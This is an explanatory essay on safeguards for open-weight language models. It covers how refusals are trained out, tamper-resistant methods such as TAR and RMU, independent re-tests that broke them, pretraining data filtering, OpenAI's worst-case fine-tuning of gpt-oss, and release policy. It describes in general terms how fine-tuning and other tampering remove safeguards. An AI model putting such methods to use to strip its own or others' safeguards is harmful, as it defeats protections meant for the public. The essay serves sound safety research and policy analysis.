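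Trained-in refusals also have drawbacks. Models still wrongly refuse some requests, and people with good reasons for wanting a more permissive model have to alter the published one or find another, though alternatives are easy to get. For a developer that has already decided to publish a general-purpose chat model, including refusals seems clearly worthwhile even if they stop only impulsive or inexperienced users.

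A developer could make a serious mistake by treating trained-in refusals as protection against skilled attackers. A company might test its model as shipped, see that it declines questions about weapons, and conclude that the weights are safe to publish. But that test shows how the model will respond to ordinary users at release, and it gives little evidence of what the model could do for someone who spends an hour removing the refusals.

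### When the evidence argues against release

In Palisade's *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues argued that future models would probably be able to do much more harm, and that developers must consider the threat from fine-tuning when they decide whether to publish weights. *Guardrails Under Test* also asks whether anyone should release a model with dangerous abilities but no robust guardrails.

There may be no good reason to withhold a model with fragile refusals if its marginal risk is low even without them. The argument for withholding weights gets stronger as the abilities the refusals restrict become more dangerous.

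Recent models have strengthened this argument. UK AISI / CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack against a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. The simulation had no active defenders and the network was designed with a route for the attack, so a real company would probably be harder to break into. The two most capable closed models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off, though the public versions have them on. If a developer published the weights of a model that strong, nobody could make users keep any safeguard on.

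Withholding one model has a limited effect if a competitor soon publishes another. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, and five months later Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong hacking abilities. The delay was still useful, because defenders with early access to the Anthropic model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that releasing GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

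Developers can also make different decisions about different models. In October 2026, Meta published Muse Spark Open with its extra safety training and kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. "Performance" may refer to commercial advantage as much as safety. Still, a developer can consistently train refusals into one model for ordinary users and withhold another because refusals wouldn't stop everyone else.

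## Safeguards built to survive tampering, and release decisions that assume none will

A developer who doesn't trust ordinary refusals has alternatives to withholding a model. One is to build a safeguard into the weights that is much harder to remove. Another is to assume that somebody will remove every safeguard, test the model without them, and publish it only if the results are acceptable.

Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it survives a stated amount of tampering. The amount matters because enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard in the weights. Casper and colleagues say the realistic aim is to make removal slow and expensive.

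### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). TAR is designed to change a model's weights so that it still behaves safely after someone fine-tunes it, whereas ordinary safety training only aims to make the model behave safely as released.

The method starts from a model that already has a conventional safeguard. The training software simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps, each a small update to the weights. It measures how much of the blocked ability has returned, then adjusts the pre-attack weights so a similar attack would recover less. It also checks that the model still handles ordinary text well. In the main experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this cycle 750 times with varied attacks.

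In symbols, the training looks for the weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

λ₁ · E[ L_TR( attack(θ) ) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over many attacks. L_TR is a penalty for leaving the tampered model able to use hazardous material. L_retain is a penalty that grows when the untampered model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, or when its internal activity on that text drifts from what it was before. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts, and were 4 and 1 in the biology experiments.

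TAR uses an L_TR that rewards the tampered model for being uncertain, with its predictions spread evenly over the possible next words. This eventually held back the simulated attacks from start to finish. The researchers also tried making the attacker's error as large as possible, but the model produced huge errors only for the first few steps of an attack and then quickly recovered.

RepNoise and Vaccine also work on the model's internal activity. RepNoise trains a model so that its activity on harmful material resembles random noise, which should leave little for fine-tuning to recover. Vaccine trains a model to keep its internal activity stable under small disturbances, so that harmful fine-tuning has less effect.

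Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) tested TAR mainly on hazardous knowledge, using a benchmark called WMDP. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover expert knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security that is related to weapons but not itself directly hazardous. Random guessing would get about 25% right. The table shows the biology results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, from the version of the paper presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference. RMU, one of several methods they compared with TAR, is a form of unlearning, or training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a finished model.

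| Safeguard | General knowledge | Hazardous biology, before tampering | Hazardous biology, after tampering (average of 26 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR kept most of its protection on average, while RMU lost nearly all of it. But six of the 26 attacks raised the TAR model's score above 50%, and a real attacker needs only one that works. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by almost 13 points. It was less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against a model with TAR and 72.5% against one with ordinary refusal training.

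The 2024 version of the paper claimed resistance to "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning, and the ICLR version claims "hundreds". The researchers had changed their tests from 28 attacks that ran for 1,000 steps by default, and sometimes for 5,000, to 26 attacks with a default of 500 steps. The ICLR version's main text gives no reason for the change, but the paper cites a re-test that criticized the work and appeared between the two versions. It also thanks five of the critics for useful discussions, so the criticism probably played a part.

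The shorter attacks recovered an average score of 64.9% from the RMU model, up from 57.7% in the 2024 version. A step count is therefore a poor measure of durability unless it comes with a description of the attacks.

### What outside tests found

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the original tests on the published TAR and RepNoise models with small changes. Xiangyu Qi had also led the 2023 experiments that weakened Llama 2-Chat's refusals with ten examples.

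The original tests fed in the fine-tuning examples in a fixed order, so each attack always gave the same result. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that, of the three attacks on TAR compared here, two failed completely and one partly succeeded. Qi and colleagues let the order vary and ran each attack five times. In its best run, each of the three raised the biology score above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. The original scores fell within the range of the new ones, so they were genuine, but they understated what a persistent attacker could do. RepNoise failed in much the same way.

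Even the wording around a question could change the test result. An early TAR model scored about as well as guessing when graded only on which answer letter it favored. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in a chat format and read the full replies, it scored above 45% without any tampering. A later TAR model didn't have this problem but reacted too strongly to harmless biology questions.

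Qi and colleagues want developers to make narrower claims, like those used to certify safes. One rating means only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Casper and colleagues found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples, whereas tests by other teams support resistance to only several hundred steps.

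The broadest comparison so far is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. These ranged from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attacks on the weights or internal activity. For each pairing of model and tampering method, the researchers searched through 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, they might have counted a model that agreed to every request but could no longer help.

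They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but smaller trials on 32-billion and 70-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

TAR and CRL, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful requests, did best among the five defences. TAR lowered the unprotected model's worst score by 0.12, but even before any tampering it also cut the share of general-ability questions answered correctly from about 45% to about 18%. CRL preserved general ability and reduced the harm from innocent fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made almost no difference against deliberate attacks.

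Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. After tuning, the defence Booster cut the harm score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. The weaker attack resembles what might happen when an honest developer's data contains a few bad examples, so these methods may be more useful against accidents than against determined attackers.

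*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that some safeguards against fine-tuning are still easy to break with tampering that takes fewer resources and involves no training.

### Removing the knowledge instead

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, but an attacker couldn't extract knowledge the model didn't have. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues published the WMDP benchmark together with RMU, a method that trains a model so that its internal activity on hazardous text resembles noise. The method is meant to preserve the model's performance on everything else.

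RMU looks successful until someone tampers with the model, which raises its score in the table from 31.2% to 64.9%. This alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there, because some of the attacks trained the model on biology text and could have retaught part of it. Qi and colleagues have better evidence from TAR and RepNoise, which also aim to remove harmful information. They fine-tuned models protected by each method on material that didn't contain the blocked information, and most of the blocked ability came back. The new material couldn't have taught that ability, so the safeguards must have been hiding it.

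Pretraining data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about hazardous biology. The simplest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, which removed about 8% of the pretraining data. In a more selective version, a small classifier reviewed some of these documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

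The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the best earlier methods had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning didn't bring back the filtered knowledge, but it quickly undid the other defence in the comparison.

This is the strongest result for any safeguard in the weights, but it has limits. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which many people could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training data may be harder to get than computing power, since WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the need for data would hold attackers back. The models were also small, had no chat training and were tested mostly on multiple-choice questions.

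A filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, filtered models did well on questions they otherwise couldn't answer. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, prevented this in an untampered model. None of the tested defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. A person who already has the right passage may need less help from a model, but an agent that can search the web may find the passage itself.

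### Why filtering works for some things and not others

Casper and colleagues conclude from several experiments that filtering lasts better when it covers a whole technical domain than when it targets a behavior, such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. Filtering has also done poorly on narrow scientific topics.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because technical knowledge consists of precise facts found in a small share of documents, and a model trained without those documents cannot easily infer them. By their account, abuse takes no special knowledge, so a model that has learned ordinary language and what people find hurtful can write a cruel message even if its training data contained few examples. Other researchers have found that models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model needs some exposure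 to harmful behavior to avoid it.

If this is right, filtering can't replace refusals. It might keep a model from learning how to work with a dangerous virus, but it won't make the model refuse to write a scam email. Its value against hacking is also uncertain, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Filtering the pretraining data did little to reduce the biology knowledge of OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general abilities that hadn't had the same reduction. With refusals trained out of both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

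This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues removed far more of the relevant text, and a model trained on half of a large dataset can still learn most of what it would have learned from all of it. But it shows that knowing a developer filtered its data isn't enough to judge the safeguard. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't disclose how much they removed.

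### Testing the model without its safeguards

Wallace and colleagues mainly wanted to know how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Before release, they played this attacker themselves. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its abilities, and trained it further in biology and hacking.

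One biology test, which requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, shows why this was necessary. The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of 20%.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. The extra hacking training made little difference, and gpt-oss still did worse than o3 on hacking tasks. Even before fine-tuning, gpt-oss had never refused those tasks.

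OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, which for biology means a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models but wouldn't substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison probably overstated how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to other open models, because OpenAI didn't give those models the same extra training. But OpenAI may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, since its specialist datasets were fairly small and its tools simple. Better tools may also appear after the release.

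If developers judge each release only by its marginal risk, a series of slightly more capable open models can reach a dangerous level even though each one looked acceptable. Wallace and colleagues recognize this and say that developers should consider absolute risk too. The reassuring result from August 2025 can't carry over to today's models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites AISI's July estimate that the leading open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking.

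The method remains useful, but few developers seem to have adopted it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that the leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running harmful fine-tuning tests before release.

### Who decides whether to publish

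*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, argued that some future models might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. It recommended that developers assess the risks before release and look for other ways to provide the benefits of openness, such as giving researchers access. A more permissive report on open-weight models, published by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) in July 2024, advised the government not to restrict them at that time, but to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. Seger and colleagues were writing about future models, while the NTIA was judging the evidence available in 2024, so they disagree less than they appear to.

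US policy is still permissive. The Trump administration has set up a voluntary safety review for new frontier models, but American open-weight models are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a mistaken decision to release a model's weights cannot be undone.

In December 2026, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs among the benefits, as Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*. Hedlin wants the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority, and warns that it will otherwise leave the field to China. Most capable open-weight models are already Chinese, so even a mandatory American review before release would be hard to apply to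 many of the models that most need it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after a developer publishes the weights, but only if the government applies them at the right points.
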